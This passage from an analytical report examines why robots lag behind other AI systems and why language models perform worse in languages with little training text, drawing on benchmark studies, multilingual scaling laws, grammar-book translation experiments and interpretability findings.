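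If high standards were the main obstacle in robotics, robots should already be common where mistakes do little harm. This is partly true, since warehouse picking robots, which can call for help, are in commercial use. But high standards can't explain why robots fail half the time at some tasks in a laboratory. A fair comparison between robots and other AI systems would give each a single attempt with no human correction.

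The tests also vary a great deal. Wen and colleagues report that π0.5 scores close to 100 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, but 28 per cent on RoboLab and 17 per cent on RoboCasa365. On the 42 tasks used for GPT-6 Astra, it scored 7 per cent. The tests differ in difficulty, and developers may have fine-tuned π0.5 differently for each. The choice of test therefore greatly affects how capable the same family of policies appears. Measuring how often human operators succeed on each test would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

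### Have robots received less money and attention?

Language models have attracted far more investment than robots. VerWey describes robot-software startups raising hundreds of millions of dollars, while plans for AI data centres run into the trillions, although those centres could also train robot models. OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division only in early 2025. Robot companies also use different components from each other, so suppliers make at most hundreds or thousands of each. These small production runs keep prices high, with a humanoid costing roughly $50,000 to $500,000, and leave suppliers little money to develop better components.

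More money would probably speed up robotics, but it is hard to say whether that would count for or against the knowledge view, because much of the new money pays for recordings. If progress is rapid, the added data may be the cause. One way to isolate the effect of effort would be to compare teams of different sizes that train on the same public recordings and test on the same robots.

### Does evolution make physical skills harder?

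The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has stored a billion years of experience in the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning only seems difficult because people haven't yet mastered it.

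Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues more precisely that a skill will be hard for AI if it is old and also mattered a lot for survival and reproduction, because evolution has then had both the time and the pressure to improve it. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is an old skill and computers still exchange information much faster than people do. Skills that meet both conditions look easy because they vary little from one person to another, whereas people regard mathematical ability as difficult because it varies much more.

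In December 2024 Erdil predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research would be among the earlier tasks AI automated, and that the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons would take longer. That has held up well so far, but mathematics and software engineering also have a lot of text and answers that a computer can check, so other theories would have predicted the same. One reader objected that physical ability can vary enormously too, as it does between an Olympic gymnast and an average person.

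If Moravec is right that the brain inherits a billion years of experience, robots lag because they lack that knowledge. Erdil thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that the genome is far too small to hold that knowledge, and concludes that evolution instead improved the brain's design and its way of learning. In that case, robots lag because their algorithms are worse, and large amounts of data can partly make up for this.

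Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a representative set of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group very interesting and concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse, so the tasks they study naturally show the pattern Moravec described.

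Narayanan also gives the example of object recognition, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics processors. The extra computing power, with the help of large collections of labelled images, was enough to make object recognition much easier. Vision is a very old skill that evolution must have worked on intensely, so age and selection pressure evidently don't make a skill permanently difficult for machines.

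His objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law. It casts much less doubt on the difficulty of handling objects, because researchers have measured that directly. To test the paradox properly, one could draw tasks at random from a list of everything people do at work and at home, then rate how hard each is for people and for AI. To separate the effects of evolution and knowledge, one would also have to compare evolutionarily old and new skills for which AI systems have similar amounts of data.

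### How much of the lag could each explanation cover?

The table gives rough judgements. "Overstates" means that ignoring the explanation makes a shortage of knowledge look more important than it is.

| Confounder | Effect on the case for a knowledge bottleneck | How much of the lag it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Arms, hands and controls | Overstates | Much of the slowness and a few impossible tasks, but few failures on tasks that operators can do |
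| Missing touch | Overstates if robots lack sensors; supports it if they lack touch recordings | A third to a half of operators' time in two simple tasks; unknown for most delicate work |
| Small models and little compute | Overstates | Possibly much of the trouble with choosing the right action; little of the trouble with precision so far |
| Slow responses | Overstates | Up to nearly half of successes with slowly moving objects; very little when objects stay still |
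| Need for reliability | Overstates when people judge robots by sales, though reliability itself takes data | Much of the wait between a demonstration and a product; none of the failures in laboratories |
| Money and attention | Unclear, because money also buys data | Possibly a large part, but nobody has isolated it |
| Inconsistent tests | Either direction | Enough to make the size of the lag itself uncertain |
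| Evolution | Supports it on Moravec's account; counts against it on Erdil's | Possibly much of the gap between robots and people, but through inherited knowledge or better learning, not as a separate cause |

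## Why are language models weaker in languages with little text?

Languages provide a cleaner test of the knowledge view than robots do, because most of the confounders are absent. When someone asks a chatbot the same question in English and in Fijian, the same network answers on the same chips, and the result doesn't depend on how good a robot's hand is. The main difference is how much text in each language the model was trained on. Languages also differ in script, grammar and closeness to English, but researchers can measure those differences and partly adjust for them.

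### How much text does each language have?

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share of the archive in each of 30 languages. English has 41 per cent, German 6 per cent and Nepali 0.05 per cent. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have about 0.0001 per cent each, so there is roughly 400,000 times as much English as Fijian. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its share. Arabic has some 370 million speakers and 0.65 per cent of the archive, while Czech has 10 million speakers and 1.15 per cent.

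Other counts give different shares. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages and puts English at only 20 per cent, just ahead of Chinese at 19 per cent. The difference between these counts matters a good deal for Chinese, but it is tiny compared with the gap between English and Fijian.

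### How large is the gap in 2026?

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models by round-trip translation. Each model translated English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, translated the results back into English. Three small language models from different companies compared each original sentence with its final version and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. For example, if the original says a composer "scored" a film, the final version should not say the composer rated it. All 29 target languages were tested with the same sentences, so their results are comparable. The judges' average ratings agreed well with those of three professional linguists, including for languages with little text.

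On the 50 hardest sentences, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.89 for Portuguese, but 0.29 for Fijian, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani. On the judges' original scale, German averaged about 4.5 (nearly all the meaning survived) and Fijian about 2.2 (a substantial part was missing or wrong).

The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Between Fijian and German, each tenfold increase in text went with a gain of about 0.12 in score. The correlation was almost as strong when Burkert and colleagues looked only at Indo-European languages or only at the others, so closeness to English doesn't explain it.

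The gap is shrinking. Between the oldest and newest models in the test, the average score for the ten languages with the least text and support rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the high-resource average rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on those ten languages. The gain for the low-resource languages is large, although high-resource languages had little room to improve and the test included few models from before 2025.

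It is hard to say why newer models do better in languages with little text. They may simply have seen more of it, since some laboratories deliberately add text in small languages, though others leave it out. In TechRadar's *A transformative moment*, Burkert attributes some of the improvement to transfer, because patterns that languages share can make up for limited text. Letting a model reason before answering also improved its translations in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average, without any new text. This gain came from better use of existing knowledge, but it is small compared with the difference of 0.59 between German and Fijian.

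The gap is much smaller in reading than in translation. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested comprehension with 559 English articles and versions of them in 17 other languages. The average gap to English was 0.077 across 16 of these languages, but only 0.016 with Portuguese as the baseline. Most of the loss therefore came from switching from English to another language, and little of it from a shortage of text. A reader can often guess an unfamiliar word from its context, but a translator has to produce the right word with the right ending. The reading and translation tests covered different languages, so the comparison is only approximate.

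The language of its instructions can also limit how well a robot performs. *Beyond English* (2026) reports tests in which simulated robots received the same instructions in several languages. Policies built on English-centred models did almost as badly with non-English instructions as with no instructions. Policies built on Qwen-VL, a model also trained on Chinese and other languages, did better.

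### How far can we trust multilingual tests?

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. MMLU-ProX, for example, translates English exam questions into 29 languages. A model can often answer such questions from factual knowledge while knowing little of the language's grammar, and a bad translation can make a question unanswerable. The questions may also reflect one culture. A model that answers questions about American law equally well in English and Swahili may know little about Kenyan law.

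INCLUDE avoids some of this by using questions from local exams. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.26 between INCLUDE scores and users' ratings of the same models, and −0.09 for a translated mathematics test. These figures come from 12 versions of six models, so they are too weak to show that higher scores go with worse models, but they give little reason to expect that users will like a model that scores well. The same study found that open models scored above 88 on round-trip translation in high-resource languages and below 50 in low-resource ones, a level it treats as unusable.

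In round-trip translation, the model can fail in either direction, and the final score doesn't show which. Another problem is that Burkert and colleagues wrote their sentences in American English, and some depend on allusions, such as calling a man a Walter Mitty. A Fijian translation may lose the allusion because few readers in Fiji would recognise it, however much Fijian text the model was trained on.

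In the other test, models had to spot grammatical errors that linguists had chosen because models missed them. The models did no better than chance in Fijian, or in Japanese and Polish, which have plenty of text. The same models did well on ordinary errors. The test used different sentences for each language, so it can't measure the gap between languages, but it shows that models miss certain errors even in languages with abundant text.

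The effect of the amount of text is also hard to separate from the effects of its quality and of developers' effort. Developers give extra training and testing to the languages with the most text, which should strengthen the correlation. A language's share of Common Crawl also doesn't distinguish clumsy machine translations from skilled writing. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of the archive. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings careful translations and public investment. If so, a modest amount of good text can help a model as much as a far larger amount of ordinary web text.

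*Translation or Recitation* finds that, in languages with extremely little text, much of the variation in published translation scores comes from overlap between training and test sentences and from how much of the language was in the model's pretraining data. Some apparent advances may therefore reflect an easier test.

### Why does a shortage of text hurt?

The simplest reason is that rare words and endings hardly ever appear in a small body of text. Epoch AI estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of good text. If about one millionth of that is Fijian, or 300 million tokens, a Fijian word that occurs once in a million tokens would appear 300 times. An equally rare English word would appear over 100 million times.

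Still, 300 million tokens is scarce only by a language model's standards. A child who hears 10,000 words a day has heard fewer than 40 million by the age of ten, yet speaks the language fluently. As with handling objects, this comparison supports the algorithm view, though a child's experience is richer than text.

A second reason is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary from the pieces that occur most often in their data, so common English words get a token each, while words in a rare script may break into many pieces. In the worst case, some tokenisers fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A letter takes one byte in English but three in Hindi or Dzongkha, so a six-letter Hindi word could become 18 tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens, users who pay by the token pay three times as much, and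 the model can fit only a third as much text into its input.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) separated the effect of script from that of the amount of text by using invented languages that no model could have seen. GPT-5 translated best into languages written in the Latin script, followed by Cyrillic, Hebrew, and Hebrew with vowel marks. Tokenisation is a likely cause, though the model had also had less training in writing the rarer scripts.

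The third reason is that languages compete for a network's limited number of parameters. Researchers call the loss of quality from adding languages the curse of multilinguality.

### Which languages help each other?

Longpre and colleagues measured both competition and transfer in ATLAS, the scaling study introduced earlier. They tested their models, which had 10 million to 8 billion parameters, in 48 languages.

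Researchers trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The curves relating performance to computation were almost parallel, so extra text and larger models seem to improve performance by about the same amount in each language. The Hindi and Swahili curves got worse only when the new text ran out and the models were trained on repeated text. This is good evidence that much of the gap comes from a shortage of text rather than any special difficulty of these languages.

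To measure transfer between languages, the researchers trained models on equal parts of two languages. A model trained only on the target language had reached a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If the second language had no effect, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens to match that loss, because only half would be in the target language. The second language helped if the mixed model needed fewer tokens than that and interfered if it needed more. The researchers measured 80 of the 1,444 language pairs directly and estimated the rest.

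English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. In Google's summary of the study, Longpre and colleagues attribute this to the quality, variety and quantity of web text in these languages. Closely related languages also helped. Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. The benefit was not always mutual. Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language.

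The average score was negative even for pairs with the same script, at −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A typical second language therefore cost the model more than it gave. But these scores combine what a language teaches with the space it takes up in the network. To separate the two, Longpre and colleagues fitted this equation to models trained on different numbers of languages:

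L = L_∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

As in the earlier scaling law, L is the loss, here in one language, L_∞ is its irreducible part, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text in each language. The exponent φ was 0.11, so a model must be larger to cover more languages. But ψ was −0.04, so the model needs slightly less text in each language when it is trained on more of them.

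To double the number of languages without losing quality, developers need a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total, or 17 per cent less text per language. To support four times as many, they need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, or 32 per cent less per language. Quadrupling the languages also takes 3.8 times as much computation, so sharing a model saves text but hardly any computation.

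If the pattern held from one language to 400, each language would need about a fifth as much text as it would alone, in a model about four times as large. That reduction is valuable, but it is very small next to the 400,000-fold difference between English and Fijian. It is also an average, and a language with a close, well-documented relative could need much less text.

### Can a model learn a language from a book?

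In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues directly compared the sample efficiency of models and people. They had models translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, using the grammar book, word list and sentence pairs described earlier. A person who did not speak Kalamang worked from the same kind of materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-4.1. The scores below are for translation into Kalamang and measure how many short sequences of characters match a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

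| Translator | Materials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best early model | Selected materials | 45.8 |
| Human linguist | Grammar and other materials | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Full grammar and other materials | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar only | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs only | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |

GPT-4.1's best scores have a margin of about 3 points, so the two later models roughly matched the person but did not clearly do better. The test was small and easy, with 50 short sentences in each direction. The person may also have learned from the test sentences during the test.

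Seth Aycock and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested the book's example sentences separately from its explanations. The examples made up less than a fifth of the text but produced most of the improvement in translation. Adding the explanations to the examples raised a Gemini model's score by only 0.7 points into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 into English. The explanations did help on their own, raising the score into Kalamang from 11 with no materials to 22.6. But the book describes Kalamang for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have helped more.

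Shaw and colleagues also ran a harder comparison in Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people in Central Africa speak. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using a dictionary and a grammar with example sentences. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences using the dictionary and the examples. Evaluators chose between each translation and a native speaker's, and a score of 100 means they chose the two equally often. The linguist scored 27 for accuracy and 12 for fluency, and the model scored 29 and 15. These differences are well within the margin of error.

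GPT-4.1 learned about as much from a book and a dictionary as a trained linguist did. This counts against the idea that language models are always far less sample-efficient than people. But the comparison included only one linguist, both sets of translations were poor, and GPT-4.1 had already learned from text in many other languages. A person who moved to a Kanuri-speaking town would also keep improving, while the model retains nothing from the book once it is removed from the input.

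Newer models still translate Kalamang poorly without help. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to translate Kalamang sentences into English with no materials, and it scored only 12 on a version of the measure that also counts matching words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11.3 with no materials, 27.8 with sections of the grammar in its input, and only 12.7 when fine-tuned instead on about 800 sentence pairs from the book.

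For Kalamang, how the model took in the book mattered a great deal. The fine-tuning, however, changed only a small set of added parameters. For two other languages, Tuatschin and Mandan, it worked better than grammar sections. Ravikumar and colleagues also made synthetic training sentences by swapping words according to the book's rules. Averaged over 32 versions of this method, the Kalamang score rose to 14.7, but the Mandan score fell below the score from real sentences alone.

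Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, compared two training methods on the same data. They gave two copies of a small model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for 11 languages and varieties. One copy learned by imitating the correct translations, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer match to the correct translation. They then gave both copies similar materials for languages the copies had not trained on.

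| Training | Romansh varieties seen in training | Kalamang | Four other new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 26 | 17 |
| Imitation | 60 | 29 | 4 |
| Reward | 52 | 35 | 25 |

Training by imitation worked best for familiar languages but made the model much worse at four of the new ones. Training with reward taught it a general skill at using reference materials, which is the kind of improvement the algorithm view predicts. But the model still needed those materials. When some or all of them were left out of both training and testing, the Kalamang score fell to 26 without the dictionary, 27 without example sentences and 17 without any materials. Leaving out the grammar lowered the score by only about one point.

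Petty and colleagues gave GPT-5 every word and rule it needed to translate invented languages, so that no knowledge was missing. It translated short sentences almost perfectly when the grammar was small. This shows that a model can use grammatical rules, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues concluded from Kalamang. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) also found some ability to learn from explanations, using artificial languages made by disguising Latin and French.

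But GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand rules and words that a human language needs. It also fell for sentences longer than about 20 words. The model chose wrong words from the list, made up new ones or left parts of the sentence untranslated. A conventional program could apply the same rules without a mistake, so these failures came from how the model used the information it had.

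## Does reasoning cross languages when facts do not?

Several research groups argue that language models transfer reasoning from one language to another much better than facts. A model that learned to solve word problems mainly in English can usually solve them in German or Chinese too. But if it learned who dubs Brad Pitt's films only from German websites, it may be unable to answer when asked in Japanese. If these groups are right, one part of capability is general, as the idea of a compact core suggests, and another part is stored knowledge that a model may have to acquire separately in each language. Robots showed a somewhat similar split, since web pretraining helped them with meaning much more than with movement.

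### One question, two steps

Many questions need both recall and reasoning, and it is often unclear from a wrong answer which one failed. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on invented facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Suppose a model was trained on this fact only in Arabic, and someone asks in English how many wheels a shop will receive if it orders 12 of Cultramive's products. The model has to recall that the products are bicycles and then work out that 12 bicycles have 24 wheels. It would score zero if it recalled cars instead of bicycles and correctly calculated 48 wheels, but also if it recalled bicycles and answered 14 because it added 2 to 12 instead of multiplying.

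Over many such questions, the expected score is roughly:

S = r·i

Here r is the probability of recalling the fact, and i is the probability of reasoning correctly once the model has it. A model with r = 0.5 and i = 0.9 scores 45 per cent, and so does one with r = 0.9 and i = 0.5. A tester can tell them apart by stating the fact, that Cultramive sells bicycles, in the question. The first model's score then rises to 90 per cent, but the second's rises only to 50.

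### Does reasoning learned in English work in other languages?

In 2022 Shi and colleagues tested models on MGSM, 250 school maths problems that translators had put into ten languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recounts that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning in English than in the language of the question. This suggested that models could apply English reasoning to other languages, but the test didn't separate reasoning from any knowledge the problems required.

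Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, did separate them. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on questions in English, tested them in nine other languages, and measured transfer as:

T = (c − g)/(1 − g)

c is the share of the questions a model answered correctly in English that it also answered correctly in the other language, and g is the accuracy of random guessing. On a four-option test g is 0.25, so a model with a c of 95 per cent has a T of 93 per cent.

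On one set of yes-or-no questions, transfer was higher for every model and language when Hu and colleagues supplied the necessary facts than when the model had to recall them. With Llama 2, it rose further as they supplied more facts. They also wrote questions that need no outside facts, such as adding two numbers, reordering a list of words, or drawing a conclusion about invented names. On these, T often exceeded 90 per cent in seven of the nine languages.

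The exceptions were languages the models handled badly, such as Arabic and Hebrew for Llama 2. Versions of the models with extra training in those two languages did much better, and transfer into Hebrew passed 95 per cent. Apparently the models could already do the reasoning but didn't know enough Hebrew to apply it. These were very simple tasks, though, such as adding 11 to 645, so the results are weak evidence about harder reasoning.

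*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) tested longer reasoning in s1, a version of the multilingual model Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on only 1,000 worked solutions, all in English. The table gives MGSM scores in per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version.

| Language of the question | Before English reasoning training | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 86.4 |
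| French | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| German | 77.6 | 84.8 |
| Bengali | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Telugu | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Swahili | 40.4 | 55.6 |

Scores rose in every language, although the new training examples were only in English. French and Swahili gained more points than English did. This is strong evidence of transfer. But Swahili still trailed English by 37 points, down from 42, so the training did little to close the gap.

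The same models' reasoning transferred less well between subjects than between languages. When Yong and colleagues let the largest model write up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, its scores rose by 11.5 points in science and mathematics and by 3.2 in business, but fell by 2 in medicine. On an English test about food customs, longer reasoning made the results considerably worse. This may be partly because medicine and customs depend more on recall, and a model can't use reasoning to recover a fact it has never read. Whatever the cause, s1 had learned a way of solving technical problems that worked in many languages, which is much less than a compact core.

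Most reasoning models think in English whatever the language of the question, and developers have trained them on far more English examples. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes that the large majority of public reasoning datasets are in English only. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes a test that removed this imbalance by training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of reasoning in each of six languages, including Swahili. Reasoning in the language of the question still did somewhat worse than reasoning in English. But training's changes to the middle of the network were largely independent of language, and swapping layers between models, with no further training, closed most of the remaining gap.

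### Do facts cross as easily?

To test recall across languages, researchers need facts that appear in only one language in a model's training data. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. The researchers wrote 384 questions from these articles, had people check them, and translated each into the other 11 languages. The model had to answer from memory.

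The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answered correctly both in the article's language and in the language being tested. The transfer score is the share of facts known to the model in the article's language that it could also produce in the other language.

| Model | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
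| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Even the best of these models lost about a third of the facts it knew when the language changed. Sharing a script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but use the same alphabet, but only 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese. In the Qwen 2.5 series, factual knowledge kept growing with model size, but the transfer score rose little beyond 14 billion parameters.

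Goldman and colleagues also tried supplying the missing information. Without it, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3 per cent. Naming the language in which the fact was documented raised the score to 70.0, adding the article's title raised it to 75.8, and supplying the article's text raised it to 96.0. The model could evidently understand the questions and express the answers, so nearly all its failures came from not recalling the facts.

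The test assumes that a language without an article on a topic has little other text about it. If a model had been trained on French text about Meister, the test would count its French answer as transfer, so the true scores may be somewhat lower.

More recent models still have the problem. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, gave the ECLeKTic questions to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their measure differs in counting every question asked outside the article's language, whether or not the model could answer it in the original. The best single-attempt method, which told the model to consider where the fact came from and then reason in a language of its choice, got 53.1 per cent correct, 15 points more than asking directly. Reasoning in the language of the question added only 6 points, and going through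 English added 9. The models therefore contained many of the missing facts, and the right language helped to retrieve them. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these six and may do better.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, translated each question and its four answer options in a general-knowledge exam into a random mixture of English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4's score fell from 81.8 to 68.6 per cent. This drop overstates the barrier, because the models tended to avoid any option that wasn't in English. When Chua and colleagues translated just one wrong option, scores rose above the all-English level.

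Their second experiment avoids this problem. They fine-tuned models on English text about 200 invented authors and then asked about those authors in several languages. Because the authors were invented, the models could not have learned about them from any other text. All the models did best in English. Further training on text that mixed languages reduced the barrier, even when the text was unrelated to the questions.

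Gaber and colleagues controlled the whole of pretraining. They put documents about 2,048 invented facts into the training text of a bilingual model, with each fact appearing up to 1,000 times in one language, the other or both. They then fitted this equation to the model's accuracy in language A:

accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents about a fact in the language of the question and in the other language, and β_A and β_B are the accuracy gained per document in each. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of a document in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. If it is 50 per cent, two Arabic documents raise accuracy on English questions as much as one English document does.

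In models with 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic and 1.9 per cent for English and Russian. It reached 5.9 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet training the small model on two languages made it slightly better at predicting English text than training it on the English half alone, so something useful was transferring between the languages, though rarely facts.

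To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues replaced the second language with a copy of English. The text and grammar were the same, but every token had a different number, so the network had no direct sign that "bicycle" in one copy meant "bicycle" in the other. The ratio was −2.6 per cent, in effect zero, and a model with 7 billion parameters did no better. When the two versions of each token shared half of their internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7 per cent. The barrier can therefore arise without differences in grammar or culture. For real Arabic, replacing each word with its English dictionary equivalent raised the ratio to as much as 12.6 per cent, which was a large improvement but left most of the barrier in place.

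These models were small by current standards, and leading models clearly do better. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model that had learned facts about people and things in English, with all Persian text about them removed from its training data. Its transfer score in Persian was 39.9 per cent. The floor, estimated from the data, was 26 per cent, so some facts had transferred but most had not.

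In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer the less drastic explanation that a model often has the fact in both languages but answers less consistently in the second. Combining several answers raised transfer by up to 12 points, which would be unlikely if the model could not reach the knowledge. Both accounts may be right for different models. Gaber and colleagues' networks mostly failed to connect the languages at all, whereas larger models seem to connect them unreliably.

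The fact barrier supports the knowledge view only in part. A model that needs every fact in every language needs far more text, but that need comes partly from how it learns. A person who speaks Arabic and English and reads in Arabic that Cultramive sells bicycles can say so in English straight away, while a model with the same information can't. A learner that stored each fact once, for all languages, would need much less text in Swahili or Fijian.

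### What happens inside the network?

A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a word. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, also converted the outputs of earlier layers into words. They used Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. When the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the early layers gave no sensible word, the middle layers gave the English word "flower", and only the last few gave the Chinese word.

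Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as representing concepts in a form that belongs to no language but is closer to English than to the others. They prefer this to the stronger reading that the model translates everything into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports their interpretation, since it found a shared region in the middle layers even in models whose training text was not dominated by English.

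Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity they can match to a concept. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and opposites became active, and the model then answered in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

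Anthropic also observed recall and inference in a single answer. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected them to Austin being the capital. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer, though Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions.

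Shared middle layers could explain why reasoning crosses languages more easily than facts do. Text in every language contains numbers, comparisons and cause and effect, so a model has many chances to connect the words for them. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2's internal activity was more similar across languages when the model reasoned from given facts than when it had to recall them. But a name like Cultramive may appear in only one language, with nothing in the text to connect its Arabic and English spellings. The model has to connect them before it can retrieve the fact. This would also explain why a shared alphabet helps so much in ECLeKTic, and why the article's title was a useful hint.

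Experiments that change a model's internal activity give more direct support. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) examines how Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, solves maths problems in languages such as Thai and Swahili. Strengthening features linked to reasoning in English or Spanish closed 25 to 33 per cent of the performance gap, without any training or translation. The model could reason better in Thai than it normally did, but most of the gap had other causes.

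### Is the problem reading the question?

The formula S = r·i leaves out understanding the question, which a model must do before it can recall or reason about anything. If someone asked about Cultramive's bicycles in Swahili, a model that took the word for "wheels" to mean "boxes" would answer 12. On a maths test, such a mistake looks like bad reasoning.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gap between languages comes from misunderstanding the question. In one example, a model misread a Swahili problem, ignoring the statement that one orange was bad, and got the wrong total. The researchers placed a correct English translation of each problem at the start of the model's reasoning. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 29.3 to 88.0 per cent in Swahili and from 69.9 to 87.7 in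 Telugu, while English stayed at about 95. On competition problems, Swahili rose from 28.8 to 50.4, against about 55 for English. The remaining gap between Swahili and English was no wider on the competition problems than on the easier ones.

Most of the model's apparent reasoning errors in Swahili therefore came from misreading the problems. However, once the model has the translation, it reads and reasons in English. The experiment shows that its English reasoning works on problems translated from Swahili, but it can't show whether the model reasons well in Swahili.

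That requires controlling the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, which Yong and colleagues did with the 14-billion-parameter version of s1. The table gives the model's MGSM scores in per cent.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Putting the question in Swahili lowered scores by 35 to 40 points, and making the model reason in Swahili lowered them by 10 to 15. Reading was the larger problem, but reasoning in Swahili lowered scores even when the question was in English, so reading can't explain the whole loss. The model may have lacked the Swahili vocabulary to write each step correctly. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because the tokeniser splits Swahili words into more pieces.

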